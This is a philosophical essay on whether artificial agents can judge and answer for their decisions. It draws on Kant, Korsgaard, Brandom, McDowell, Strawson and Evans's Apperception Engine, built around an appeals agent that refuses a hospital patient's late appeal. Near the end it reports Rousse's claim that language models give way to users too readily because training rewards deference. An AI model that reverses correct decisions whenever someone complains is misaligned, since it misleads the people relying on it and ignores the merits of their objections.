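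In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that a judging mind cannot see itself as a mechanism that something else operates. This helps Pippin, but Sellars could accept it too, because it is about how such a mind must regard itself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant considers what we would be if things in time were things in themselves. He says that self-consciousness would then make a human being a "thinking automaton", and that its awareness of its own spontaneity would be a delusion if it mistook this for freedom. He could evidently conceive of a self-conscious thinker without absolute spontaneity. Sellars therefore seems to be right that Kant's theory of thinking does not rule out a spiritual automaton, even if such a thinker could not see itself as one while making up its mind.

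### Maxims and duty

In Kant's theory of action, the clerk does something more definite than begin a series of events. Kant says in his 1793 book on religion that an incentive can determine the will only if the person has incorporated it into his maxim, the general rule on which he acts. Allison calls this the Incorporation Thesis. Suppose the claimant was once rude to the clerk, and his irritation inclines him to refuse her. He refuses out of irritation only if he makes it his rule, perhaps without putting it into words, to deny the benefit of the doubt to people who annoy him. The irritation does not move him mechanically, as a spring moves a clock hand, and he is responsible for refusing because he adopted the rule.

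Kant's text is obscure here, and interpreters disagree about what incorporation involves. More plausibly, it consists in treating an inclination as a reason, which is itself something a person does. It can hardly be a separate conscious decision before every action, since people seldom make one.

The clerk's maxim also determines whether an action that conforms to duty has moral worth. Suppose one clerk accepts the appeal because he fears a complaint, and another accepts it because the claimant's right to a fair hearing is reason enough for him. Kant says that the first obeys the letter of the moral law and the second obeys its spirit. He also denies moral worth to accepting the appeal only out of sympathy, because the sympathy that happens to agree with duty this time could lead the clerk to break the rules for someone else.

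Kant says we can observe actions that break the moral law and, at least in ourselves, the knowledge that they break it. But we cannot observe other people's maxims, or sometimes even our own. So when an artificial agent decides correctly, as with the frightened clerk, we can tell only that the decision conformed to duty.

In his book on religion, Kant also distinguishes a merely rational being from one that is also accountable. A merely rational being can compare its situation with that of others and work out how to get what it wants, but its reason serves incentives other than the moral law. An accountable being can treat that law as a sufficient incentive in itself, which Kant connects with a feeling of respect. So skill at reasoning towards goals, which artificial agents have in some measure, would not by itself make them accountable.

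### Whether Kant's view rules machines out

Oluwaseun Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, argues that AI systems cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense. They lack negative freedom because causes determine what they do, and positive freedom because they cannot give themselves the moral law. Their rules come from programming and patterns in data.

The argument about negative freedom would also rule out the clerk's freedom, because on Kant's view natural causes determine all of his observable behaviour too. If this doesn't stop him from being free, it cannot by itself stop a machine from being free. The argument about positive freedom is better, because a system that only executes rules from outside is not governing itself. But the causal history of an artificial agent's rules isn't enough to show that it is only doing that, since the clerk also learned his rules from outside sources,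 including parents, teachers and a staff manual.

The fact that people built an artificial agent does not settle whether it can answer for what it does. Kant considered a similar worry about human beings. If God made us, our actions would seem to come from another being, and we would be like the mechanical figures that Jacques de Vaucanson built in the eighteenth century. Kant answered that God creates things in themselves and does not cause what they do in time. He could not say this of engineers, who work in time on ordinary materials. Yet parents and teachers also work in time, and Kant held that a bad education does not excuse a liar.

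Kant's theory therefore offers no test that an artificial agent could pass or fail. He accepts that we have the same problem with people, since the real merit or guilt of actions, even our own, remains hidden from us and we can base our judgements only on empirical character. The theory lacks a test on either reading of his distinction between appearances and things in themselves. On the two-world reading, we would need to know about an object we can never experience. On the two-aspect reading, everything that appears, even a turnspit, also has an aspect in itself, so we would still need grounds for thinking of the machine as acting on reason.

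Kant says that in lifeless and merely animal nature we find no ground for supposing that anything but natural causes is at work. Human beings are different because each of us is aware of his own thinking and of being under an obligation. That awareness is evidence only of one's own freedom, which each person presumably extends to others because they resemble him. An artificial agent resembles him less. It can write "I ought to have read the letter", but this is weak evidence that it is aware of an obligation, because it learned from text by people, which is full of such sentences. On Kant's view, then, we cannot know whether the agent is free, and the presumption is that it is not. The same ignorance makes noumenal freedom useless for deciding whom to ask for reasons, since a claimant cannot check that a clerk is free before she demands an answer from him.

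Sanwoolu thinks that AI systems could follow Kantian principles without being moral agents. A child who tells the truth because her parents forbid lying does the right thing before she understands why. Similarly, a system could form maxims and test them against Kant's rule that one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a universal law, but it would be imitating Kantian deliberation rather than acting from duty.

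Critics of Kant object that the test doesn't determine which maxim to try. Someone who has promised Toby $5,000 might test the maxim of keeping promises, but if he made the promise under duress, the maxim should include that fact. Sanwoolu replies that people use practical judgement to revise a maxim in the light of the case, and that the transformer has a functional equivalent. The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Its self-attention mechanism weighs the parts of a text in relation to one another and so can pick out what matters in context.

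Sanwoolu asked Google's model Gemini about Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer was that Harry's maxim was to use such an oven even though it wastes resources, and that this maxim failed the test. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini suggested that Harry might be using the oven because he could not afford a better one, and described that case as "trickier". Although one exchange cannot show how reliably a model does this, it does show that the verdict depends on how the act is described, and Gemini had no way to determine which maxim was Harry's.

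The hospital patient would face the same difficulty. An agent that tested the maxim "I will enforce deadlines equally so that decisions become final" could well approve it and reject her appeal. To reach the right result, the agent would first have to recognise that the maxim should take account of her thirty-three days in hospital. She might then have her appeal heard, but on Sanwoolu's account the agent would deserve no moral credit for that, or blame if it had rejected her appeal.

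## Explaining answerability within nature

Nobody can check whether something has a noumenal self, so an account of answerability that helps us decide whom to ask for reasons has to find the source of answerability in the natural world. But natural causes seem unable to supply it. Suppose a clerk refuses an appeal. His tiredness, his training and his memory of an earlier fraud may explain the refusal, and causes of the same kind would have explained an acceptance. Even a complete list of these causes would not show that the refusal was a mistake or make the clerk responsible for correcting it.

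Graves says an explanation of norms has to account for how they oblige people without compelling them, give a standard for assessing what people do, and can be broken. A roof tile, by contrast, can't break the law of gravity. Philosophers who want to explain norms within nature have looked for their source in how people deliberate, hold one another to what they say, and grow up, and in feelings such as resentment.

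### Korsgaard on what deliberating involves

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can think about their own thoughts. On her account, other animals act on their desires and believe their perceptions without attending to either, but a person can attend to a desire and ask whether to act on it. Once the clerk notices that he feels like refusing the appeal, the feeling no longer settles what he will do. As long as he keeps reflecting, he can't go ahead without a reason. Korsgaard uses "reason" to mean success in this kind of reflection, so the clerk has a reason to refuse if his impulse survives his scrutiny.

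Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that acting for a reason means acting on a principle, and that a free will has to adopt its own. The principle a person adopts depends on his "practical identity", a description under which he values himself and finds his life worth living. The clerk may think of himself as a father, a union member and a fair-minded official, and each of these identities gives him reasons to do some things and rules out others. A fair-minded official can't throw away a discharge letter unread and still think of himself as one. Korsgaard adds that the verdict he reaches on reflection has authority over him even when it lacks the power to move him, and that if he ignores it, he punishes himself with guilt.

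A clerk who thought of himself only as the steward of his own interests would have an egoist's reasons. Korsgaard admits that her argument so far establishes no moral obligation. She then argues that people can give up particular roles, but because they are human, they need some practical identity in order to act at all. She concludes that anyone who values one of his roles must also value his own humanity, which is the source of his reasons.

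This still doesn't give the clerk any obligation to the claimant. To be consistent, he must accept that her humanity matters to her as his does to him, but he could accept that and go on ignoring her. Korsgaard recognizes this problem and tries to solve it with Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be private to one speaker. She thinks reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. This looks like the weakest part of her case, and answerability depends on it, because the claimant wants the clerk to owe a reply to her and not only to his own self-respect.

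Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, attacks the argument at an earlier point. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they bind me only if I have a reason to play, and the rules don't provide that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Korsgaard holds that whoever acts is trying to make himself into a unified agent. Enoch imagines a creature that hears this and doesn't care. It is happy to be a "shmagent", which does things very similar to actions but without that aim. If there is no reason to be an agent instead of a shmagent, the norms of agency don't bind it. If there is such a reason, at least one reason comes from somewhere other than agency.

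Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls within agency, since playing chess and applying for a job are both ways of being an agent. Second, a player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether agency is worth it, because only agents can weigh reasons. Even a person deliberating about suicide is following the standards of agency, since she is asking whether there is good enough reason to end her life. A shmagent who argues with Korsgaard is therefore already exercising agency.

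Ferrero's reply works against a shmagent who argues, but not against one who never asks the question. He accepts that some things are wholly indifferent to agency, and that agency might fail to justify itself when agents examine it. Being unable to leave a game also isn't obviously a reason to respect its rules, any more than being conscripted is obviously a reason to respect the army's. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if there is no further reason to be an agent. This seems right as far as it goes. A woman who touches a hot stove has a reason to pull her hand away, without needing a reason to be a creature that feels pain. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also finds the objection overrated, because both sides have mistaken where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

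An artificial agent might be a shmagent that never asks for reasons. Korsgaard's argument concerns what follows if something deliberates in her sense, but it can't establish that a particular system does. To deliberate in that sense, the appeals agent would have to be able to hold back a refusal it was about to issue, ask whether the late date was really a reason to refuse, and act on the answer. It would also need a conception of itself that ruled out some refusals. The department's instructions may describe it as a fair and careful decision-maker, but that is a job description an official could easily rewrite, and not yet a description under which the agent values itself.

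### Brandom on holding one another to commitments

Graves doubts that a practical identity can be as private as Korsgaard sometimes suggests. Whether someone is a teacher or an artist is not simply up to him. If it were, nothing he did could count as failing in the role. Other people need a say in whether he fills it. Brandom starts from this point, drawing on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

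In *Heroism and Magnanimity*, Brandom (2018) says that people in traditional societies took authority and duty to be features of the world, like the weight of stones. Enlightenment thinkers replaced this with the idea that nobody had authority over anyone until people began treating each other as superiors and subordinates. Social contract theories, for example, hold that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed. Hegel, as Brandom reads him, applies the idea to commitments of every kind, including those people take on when they make a judgement.

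The recognition has to be mutual. In one of Brandom's examples, I count as a formidable player at my chess club only if the players I regard as formidable regard me as formidable too. Similarly, the clerk is bound by what he writes because others hold him to it and he accepts their right to do so.

Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, explains how answerability works in conversation. Brandom treats an assertion as a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons", in which each player keeps score of the others' commitments and entitlements. A player committed to a claim must make it if suitably prompted and must answer suitable challenges to it, while a player entitled to a claim is permitted to make it.

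When the clerk writes that the claimant had no good reason for the delay, the claimant can add to his score a commitment to the claim that she could reasonably have appealed in time. She then points to the discharge letter. If he has no reply, she and the tribunal will stop counting him as entitled to the refusal, but he stays committed to it until he withdraws it.

If commitments depend on how people treat one another, Brandom must explain how a whole community can be wrong. There are some things it can't be wrong about, such as his example of a tribe's greeting gesture, which is whatever the tribe treats as one. But a whole department could wrongly agree that hospital patients always have time to write appeals. Brandom replies that every scorekeeper keeps two sets of books on each player, one for what the player acknowledges and one for what the player is really committed to.

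Graves illustrates this with a murder mystery. Inspector Japp believes that Colonel Mustard is in the billiard room, but he doesn't know that Mustard is the murderer. Mustard's accomplice, who does know, can say that Japp is unknowingly committed to the murderer's being in the billiard room. Anyone who keeps score in this way already distinguishes what people take to be true from what is true, and can apply the distinction to a department whose members all agree. But all scorekeepers use their own view of the facts to work out what others are committed to, so the method doesn't explain what makes one scorekeeper's account correct. If the question is about hospital patients, the facts about those patients presumably determine which account is correct.

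Brandom also has to explain how people can make norms and still be subject to them. He answers that people's past attitudes set the standard for their present ones. Through what he calls "recollection", someone looks back over earlier uses of a concept and picks out a series that gradually revealed what it had meant all along. Similarly, a tribunal might read decades of decisions on late appeals and find a principle about illness that no single decision had stated. The clerk can then be wrong by that principle. But a later tribunal might select different decisions and find a different principle, so past decisions seem to constrain the clerk more than they constrain the tribunal.

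Another objection is that people must already be bound by norms before they can recognise each other. My treating you as committed to something counts only if I have the standing to keep track of your commitments and can get them right or wrong. If I get that standing from you, and you get yours from me, it is hard to see how either of us could begin. Brandom replies, on Hegel's behalf, that the community and the standing of its members come into existence together. Two people can become spouses at the same moment, without either having been one first. But marriage relies on existing laws, and the first people to recognise each other had none. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom accepts that his account relies on norms at every level. His account keeps answerability within nature because it appeals only to people and their practices, but it does not construct norms out of facts that involve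 none.

The claimant can already keep score on the appeals agent by treating its letter as a commitment. That doesn't make the agent a participant, because people can do the same with a ventriloquist's dummy. To be one, the agent would have to keep score too. It would have to register that the discharge letter challenges its refusal, defend the refusal or withdraw it, and treat the claimant as someone whose objections count. People would also have to accept it as a party to the argument.

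### Sellars and McDowell on growing into reasons

Simonelli reports that several philosophers, most notably John McDowell, think Brandom describes judging only from the scorekeeper's point of view and leaves out that of the person making up her mind. Simonelli tries to combine the two. The judgements others regard the clerk as entitled to make correspond to those he can make, and the judgements they regard him as committed to correspond to those he can't help making. If he reads the discharge letter and has no doubts about it, he can't help judging that the claimant was in hospital.

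McDowell's own account starts from Sellars's view that knowledge belongs in the "logical space of reasons". Natural science makes things intelligible in a different way, by bringing events under laws that don't involve justification. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell argues that, despite this difference, reasons need neither reduce to scientific laws nor lie outside nature, because there is more to nature than those laws describe.

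McDowell borrows from Aristotle the idea of a "second nature", meaning the habits of thought and action people acquire through upbringing. A baby doesn't know what a promise is. Adults teach her to talk, explain things, and praise and scold her, until she can see that having promised to come is a reason to come. Human biology makes this development possible, upbringing completes it, and neither is supernatural. He thinks that such reasons exist whether or not anyone notices them, and that a good upbringing enables people to recognize them.

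Sellars distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, but this is a duty for whoever looks after the clock, not for the clock. A child learning to talk starts out in the same position as the clock, because it is her parents who ought to see to it that she says "red" when she sees red things. Later she grasps the rule herself, corrects her own mistakes and teaches other children. This explains how newcomers join a community that already has rules, but not how the first such community began.

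An obvious objection is that "second nature" only names what needed explaining. The question was how a creature whose behaviour has causes can also be bound by reasons, and McDowell answers that people with a decent upbringing are bound by them. He replies that the question seems urgent only to someone who assumes that nature contains only what scientific laws describe, and he doesn't think a further philosophical theory is needed.

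He also doubts that biological facts could settle what we have reason to do. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism", he imagines a wolf that acquires the power to reason. Wolves need to hunt in packs, but this wolf can ask why it shouldn't laze through the hunt and still take its share of the meat. Telling it what wolves need would not answer its question.

McDowell's reply works well against the suspicion that reasons would have to be supernatural, but it is less useful for unfamiliar cases. Adults recognise a second nature in one another because they share one, which doesn't help them know what to look for in something with a very different history.

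The appeals agent was trained rather than brought up. Its developers adjusted it until its outputs scored well, which puts it in the same position as Sellars's clock. It ought to handle discharge letters in a certain way, but the developers and the department have the duty to make sure it does. To be answerable in McDowell's sense, the agent would have to come to see a discharge letter as a reason and be able to criticise the standards it had learned. McDowell says nothing that limits this change to living things, but he also doesn't say how an outsider could tell that it had happened.

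### Strawson on resentment and what it demands

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) approached responsibility through the feelings of people who hold others responsible. He addressed a dispute between compatibilists, whom he called "optimists", and incompatibilists, whom he called "pessimists". The optimists defended blame and punishment on the grounds that they regulate behaviour. The pessimists felt that this left out whether anyone deserved to be punished, and they tried to restore desert by adding a freedom that determinism would rule out. Strawson agreed that the optimists' defence left something out, but he thought it was already present in ordinary human relationships.

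If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent him far more if he acted out of contempt. Resentment is a response to another person's ill will or indifference, and gratitude is a response to goodwill. Strawson calls these "reactive attitudes", along with others such as indignation, which people feel on behalf of others, and guilt, which they feel about their own conduct. All of them rest on a demand that people show one another some degree of goodwill. He says that to make this demand is to be prone to such feelings.

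According to Strawson, an excuse such as "He didn't know" leaves this demand in place, because it shows that the injury involved no ill will. But if someone is exempt, for example because "He's a hopeless schizophrenic", we stop making the demand of him. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the "objective attitude", and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We may fight or even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

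Strawson uses this distinction to argue that determinism is irrelevant. We take the objective attitude towards someone because he is deluded, say, or very young, and never because his behaviour is determined in whatever sense all behaviour may be. Nobody supposes that children's behaviour gradually stops being determined as they grow up. Nor could determinism imply that everyone is abnormal. Strawson also thinks that no theory could in practice make us give up ordinary relationships. If we could choose, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, whether or not determinism is true. On this view, the claimant may resent the clerk without first settling whether the clerk could have acted otherwise.

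But people might be unable to stop resenting one another even if the practice were unjust. Strawson answers that we can criticise and change particular reactions from within the practice, but that the practice as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compares it to learning from experience, which we never chose to do and couldn't stop doing, though we can improve our methods.

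Interpreters disagree about how this defence works. Some take Strawson to mean that we are psychologically incapable of giving up the reactive attitudes, and others that nobody can challenge a whole practice using ideas that get their meaning from it. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that the central passage doesn't say what either reading would lead one to expect. McGeer (2014) finds three strands that support each other: respect for natural human commitments, attention to how people actually hold each other responsible, and an appeal to good consequences. The third would justify the practice from outside after all. It also fits Strawson's remark about gains and losses, though he insists that social usefulness alone leaves out something vital.

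Between human beings, it may be enough to revise the practice of blame from within. If we came to think that some group of offenders had been unable to understand what others wanted of them, we would have a reason to stop resenting them, even without a general theory of blame. Strawson's appeal to what we can't give up has little force with artificial agents. People do get angry with software, but nothing in ordinary human life commits them to treating it as a member of the moral community. They can choose whether to treat it that way, so by Strawson's own argument they should consider what they would gain and lose.

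Strawson's grounds for exempting people give mixed results when applied to the appeals agent. It is not deluded about the claimant's dates, but there is no clear sign that it bears her goodwill or ill will, or that it could feel guilty about the refusal. Strawson thinks that someone wholly incapable of guilt falls outside the moral demand.

A young child can't yet feel guilt as adults do, but parents treat her partly as responsible, and through this practice she gradually becomes so. People might try something similar with artificial agents, but parents have good evidence that children grow into responsible adults, and nobody has that evidence about machines. The claimant's anger would not educate the agent either, unless someone recorded her complaint and used it in the agent's instructions or in training a later model. For now, the objective attitude seems to suit the agent better, so the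 department should test, correct and restrict it.

The table applies the four accounts to the agent that refused the hospital patient's appeal.

| Account | What it demands | How the appeals agent compares |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | The agent steps back from an impulse, asks whether it is a reason, and acts on a principle that expresses how it values itself. | It can write out the question, but this doesn't show that the answer decides the case. Its role comes from instructions that officials can rewrite. |
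| Brandom | The agent and other people hold each other to commitments, and each defends or withdraws a claim when challenged. | The claimant can treat its letter as a commitment, but nothing in the set-up obliges it to consider her objection. |
| Sellars and McDowell | The agent has grown into seeing considerations as reasons and can criticise the standards it learned. | Its training shaped its outputs to meet other people's standards. Whether it sees the discharge letter as a reason is unknown. |
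| Strawson | Others can sensibly demand goodwill from the agent, and it can feel guilt when it fails to show it. | It reads the dates correctly but gives no clear sign of goodwill, ill will or guilt. |

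## Whether a machine can judge or only calculate

For Kant, to judge is to combine what the senses supply into a claim about an object. Computer programs also combine data, so one way to find out whether a machine could judge is to build one to Kant's description. Richard Evans, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, tries this in *The Apperception Engine* (2022), using the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason* as the design for a machine-learning program. He thinks Kant's account can be used this way because Kant asked what any system would have to do to have experience, not only how human beings do it.

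### How the Apperception Engine works

The Apperception Engine receives a sequence of unlabelled sensor readings. Evans thinks a program that only learned to predict the next reading would not yet have made sense of them. The engine searches for a world that would explain the readings, and this search has three parts.

The program groups the readings into moments, because readings that arrive one after another may show parts of a single scene. In Kant's example, someone looking over a large house sees its parts in turn, though they all exist at once. The program sorts the readings under concepts using a small neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values. It also writes a theory that lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, rules for what follows what, and constraints on what can be true together.

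A theory has to meet four unity conditions, which Evans takes from Kant:

- All objects lie within a single space at every moment.
- A judgement backs each connection the program makes. If it takes one state of a thing to follow another, the theory must contain a causal rule leading from one to the other.
- Each judgement about a thing has some particular state of that thing behind it, so the program can't posit an object and leave its properties blank.
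- Every concept appears in an either-or judgement, such as "every sensor is on or off, but not both".

Many theories usually pass. The program then ranks them, favouring short theories and those that draw finer distinctions between readings. Evans says Kant gives no guidance on how to choose among them.

In one experiment, Evans gave the program fifty noisy readings from two light sensors, a and b. Each reading was one of eight shades of grey. Each of the 49 gaps between readings may or may not separate two moments, so there are 2^49 ways to group the readings, or more than 500 trillion. The program found a grouping and sorted the shades under two concepts, which we can call "on" and "off", leaving one shade ambiguous. A simple pattern then appeared: both sensors are on, then only a is off, then only b is off, and the sequence repeats.

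The program explained this pattern with two rules: if a sensor is off at one moment, then at the next moment it is on, and its right-hand neighbour is off. These rules would fail with only two sensors, because neither a nor b is off at the first moment, so nothing could turn a off at the second. The program therefore added a third sensor, c, which supplies no readings, and placed all three in a ring.

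| Moment | Sensor a | Sensor b | Sensor c (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

To meet the unity conditions, the program also gave c a particular shade of grey at every moment.

Kant distinguished judging from associating, and the program's theory counts as a judgement, at least in form. It describes sensors, including one that nobody has observed, and later readings could show that the theory is wrong. So machines can do more than associate one input with another.

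### What the tests found and what the program lacks

Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, tested the Apperception Engine in several domains. In each, it had to predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in missing ones, and it did significantly better than the neural networks they compared it with. Evans (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, added that the program had not been designed for the induction tasks it was tested on. It performed noticeably worse when he switched off any one of the four unity conditions.

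These are early results, and the comparison predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of which approach is stronger now. The effect of switching off the conditions matters more here, because it suggests that Kant's requirements help the program succeed. They also let it learn from very little data, whereas a well-known game-playing system that Evans cites needed 200 million frames of Atari games, or about forty days of non-stop play, to reach human performance. People can also read the program's theories and check them. Evans reports that the theory it learned from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, was provably correct.

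But the unity conditions don't guarantee a good theory. The fifty light readings also fit a theory in which every shade counts as "on" and nothing ever changes. This theory meets all the conditions without any causal rules. The program rejects it only because Evans's ranking favours finer distinctions. A clerk who treated every letter as a feeble excuse could be equally coherent, so he would need something besides unity to make him look closely at the letters.

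The program's language is also very limited. It has no symbol for "not" and no way to express possibility, so it could not directly state the rule that excuses a claimant who *could not* reasonably have appealed in time. The program takes in the whole sequence at once, so it would have to build a new theory from scratch if a new reading arrived. Evans also did not try to implement the "I think", so the program combines readings into one world but does not represent the resulting theory as something it believes.

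The Apperception Engine also differs from human judges because of how Evans reads Kant on causes. For Kant, perceiving a change involves taking it to fall under a causal law, and Evans requires the program to have found that law. Béatrice Longuenesse, a Kant scholar, thinks that perceiving a change only commits us to looking for one. Evans set her reading aside partly because a program that merely assumed there was some law could not predict anything. But her reading is closer to ordinary life. A clerk can see that the ink on a letter has faded without knowing why, and he can then look for the cause. The program is never in that position, because it accepts a change only once it has a rule for it.

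### Rules a program writes for itself

Sanwoolu objected that artificial moral agents get their rules from outside. Evans has a partial answer, because the program wrote the rules about the three sensors itself and then used them to predict what would happen next. Evans thinks Kant saw the mind in the same way, as free to make any rules that satisfy the unity conditions but bound by the ones it makes.

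Evans has developed this into the idea of a self-legislating machine, a program that reprograms itself. He wants to explain how a machine's states could be about something in their own right. A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. In a self-legislating machine, a state would get its meaning from the rules the machine had made, roughly as a piece of wood counts as a bishop under the rules of chess.

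This still doesn't connect the machine's rules to the world, since a machine could have coherent rules for using the word "late" and be wrong about which appeals were late. Evans therefore adds recollection, the idea Brandom draws from Hegel. Each time the machine changed its rules, it would treat the earlier ones as partly successful attempts to describe the same things. It would then be letting those things determine whether its rules were right, and its current rules would be open to correction too.

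We can test this proposal with Wittgenstein's example of a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he thinks a certain sensation has come back. He has only his own impression to check whether he has used the sign correctly, so whatever seems right to him is right. Wittgenstein concluded that we can't speak of "right" in such a case. A machine that makes its own rules might be in the same position.

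The Apperception Engine has one advantage over the diarist when it makes predictions: it can't change the readings that test them. If its theory implies that sensor b will be off and the next reading is bright, that reading counts against the theory. But the program also sets which shades count as "off" and which readings belong together. When it searches again, it may find a theory in which that bright shade had been "off" all along. Nothing in its design requires it to keep the old rule, so the failed prediction then doesn't count as a mistake.

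A machine that wrote a history of its own rules would have a record of what it had changed, but it could always make its latest rule come out best. If the machine had light sensors, the next reading might contradict that rule. The appeals agent has no comparable check on many of its concepts. Suppose it had concluded that eleven days at home is always a reasonable opportunity to appeal. No date in the hospital patient's file would show that it was misusing the phrase. The claimant or a tribunal could point this out, but that would correct the agent only if it took their objections as evidence of what the phrase means. A machine that makes its own rules therefore also needs correction from outside if there is to be a difference between its being right and seeming right. For a concept like reasonableness, that correction has to come largely from people.

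Evans discusses a different point of Wittgenstein's, that rules don't cover every case. We have no rule for whether to call something a chair if it keeps vanishing and reappearing, or for what time it is on the sun. Evans concludes that a thinker has to keep making new rules, and says that one who stopped would be "merely a machine". A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training may not meet that standard, although a system built around the model could write new rules into its notes.

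### Reckoning and caring about the truth

Brian Cantwell Smith (2017) said in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk in Toronto, that given what we currently understand, we are likely to build only systems that reckon, his term for the calculative rationality that computers excel at. In another talk, *Reckoning and Judgment – The Promise of AI*, he applied the term both to older AI, which follows explicit logical rules, and to newer AI, which learns statistical patterns.

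In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Cantwell Smith describes judgement as careful deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Someone who judges can tell a thing from a representation of it, and the actual from the merely possible, and cares about these differences.

Suppose a typing error in the claimant's discharge letter dates her discharge ten years in the future. Someone who keeps in mind that the letter is about a real patient will see that the date is wrong. The appeals agent might also catch the error by comparing the letter with the date her appeal arrived. Cantwell Smith could reply that the agent would only be comparing one representation with another.

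But the clerk has never seen the ward either. He also compares documents, and he can telephone the hospital if they conflict. He defers to the world by treating the documents as evidence and rejecting them when better evidence arrives. An agent with the right tools could request the hospital's own record and do the same. Thomas Hobbes thought that human reasoning was itself only calculation.

The remaining requirement is that the truth should matter to whoever judges. A bored clerk may not care whether the claimant was in hospital, but he has still judged that she had no excuse, and she can still ask him why. Cantwell Smith's account seems to describe judging well, and he accepts that people often fall short of it. He could answer that the bored clerk is at least capable of caring and ought to. The clerk and the agent would then differ in their capacity to care, and calling the agent's work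 calculation would not settle whether it has that capacity, because a person who cares may also judge by calculating.

Cantwell Smith advises using reckoning systems only where people are prepared to take responsibility for every piece of data and every inference. The department could follow this advice by letting the agent count the days and leaving an official to decide whether eleven were enough. Dividing the work this way would be harder across a whole benefits system, and his distinction gives little help in deciding where to divide it.

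### Hui on judging without a rule

Yuk Hui's *Kant Machine* (2026) uses Kant to reach a similarly negative conclusion. According to Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, Hui traces rule-based AI to Descartes and data-driven AI to Hume, and places Kant between them. Evans gives much the same history, but he treats Kant's position as something to build, while Hui uses it to show what computation can't do.

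Hui wants to go beyond the Turing test, which a machine passes by imitating human conversation. To pass his "Kant test", a machine would have to genuinely give itself moral laws. Hui thinks current systems fall short because moral action requires freedom and reflective judgement, which cannot be fully calculated.

Kant used the term "reflective judgement" for cases where someone starts with a particular case and has to find the rule for it. An official who knows that illness excuses a late appeal only has to apply that rule to the hospital patient. But suppose another claimant was healthy and missed the deadline because he was sitting with his dying mother, and the guidance doesn't mention such cases. The official must ask why illness is an excuse and whether the same reason covers this claimant.

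The Apperception Engine also starts with particulars and searches for rules entirely by calculation, so calculation can at least move from cases to rules. Hui could object that Evans chose in advance both the language for the rules and the measure of a good theory, whereas reflective judgement has no ready-made measure. This objection to Evans's program is fair, but it applies less clearly to a language model, which can propose a principle about dying relatives in ordinary English. Even so, the model's developers chose which kinds of output to reward.

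The Kant test would also be impossible to mark, since Kant thought nobody can observe freedom. The Turing test requires less, but people can run it.

Roome criticises Hui for placing moral reasoning almost entirely inside one mind. In Roome's view, people develop judgement slowly, through shared practices and in the presence of others. He thinks the immediate danger is that overworked people will hand difficult moral decisions to fluent systems. If the department's officials stopped reading late appeals, they might lose the ability to notice a case that the guidance did not cover.

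### Rousse's six capacities

A more practical approach is to ask which abilities a system would need in order to answer for its claims. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, lists six:

1. guiding oneself by the norms of a practice, which includes being able to withdraw one's commitment to them;
2. turning experience into commitments about what is so;
3. keeping those commitments over time;
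4. noticing when they conflict with one another or with new evidence;
5. revising them when they prove mistaken, and being motivated to do so;
6. explaining all this to other people on request.

Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, doesn't think people use these abilities all the time, but they need to be able to when a habit fails or someone challenges them.

A program could keep commitments. The department could store each ruling with its grounds and treat it as standing until someone withdrew it. Rousse mentions truth-maintenance systems, which record how stored beliefs depend on one another. If the agent had refused the appeal because it doubted the discharge letter, and the hospital then confirmed the letter, such a system could find that refusal and reopen it. It could also detect a conflict between "in hospital on day twenty" and "at home on day twenty". Conflicts about what was reasonable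 would be much harder to detect.

Rousse objects that a system must treat its earlier outputs as positions it took, and that current language models don't do this. What a model picks up in one conversation normally has no effect on the next. This is a good objection to a model on its own, but the appeals agent also has case records. Its designers could make it check every new ruling against past ones and reopen either the new ruling or the old one when they conflict. That would give its past rulings some of the force of commitments.

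A program can also turn its inputs into claims about the present situation, as the Apperception Engine does with light readings. Rousse would also want it to be able to ask whether its evidence is good. He says a cat can't do this when it hears a tin opener and runs to the kitchen expecting food. A program that stored the evidence for each claim and rechecked it would come closer than the cat does. It could also explain its claims by printing that evidence. A language model could write the claimant a clearer explanation, but it might not be true.

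Revision is harder. When a model replies "You are right, I was mistaken", Rousse says, it may only be producing a suitable response. He calls this causal updating, as opposed to normative revision, in which a thinker withdraws a claim because something has shown it to be false. Rousse thinks current models yield too easily, partly because developers train them on human ratings that reward deference to the user. If the appeals agent reversed its decision whenever anyone complained, the hospital patient would win her appeal, but so would people with no excuse, and her discharge letter would have made no difference.

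A clerk's changes of mind have causes too, so it is better to draw Rousse's distinction by asking which objections change the outcome. An agent that reopened the case when it received a genuine discharge letter, but not when someone just repeated a complaint, would be responding to the merits of the objection. Calculation does not rule this out, but whether a given system does it reliably has to be tested.

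It is less clear that a program could guide itself by norms in Rousse's sense. The appeals agent can apply the department's rules and even write that one of them is unfair. A clerk who thought a rule was cruel could refuse to apply it and accept the consequences. An agent could also be built to refuse, but it might then only be carrying out another instruction.

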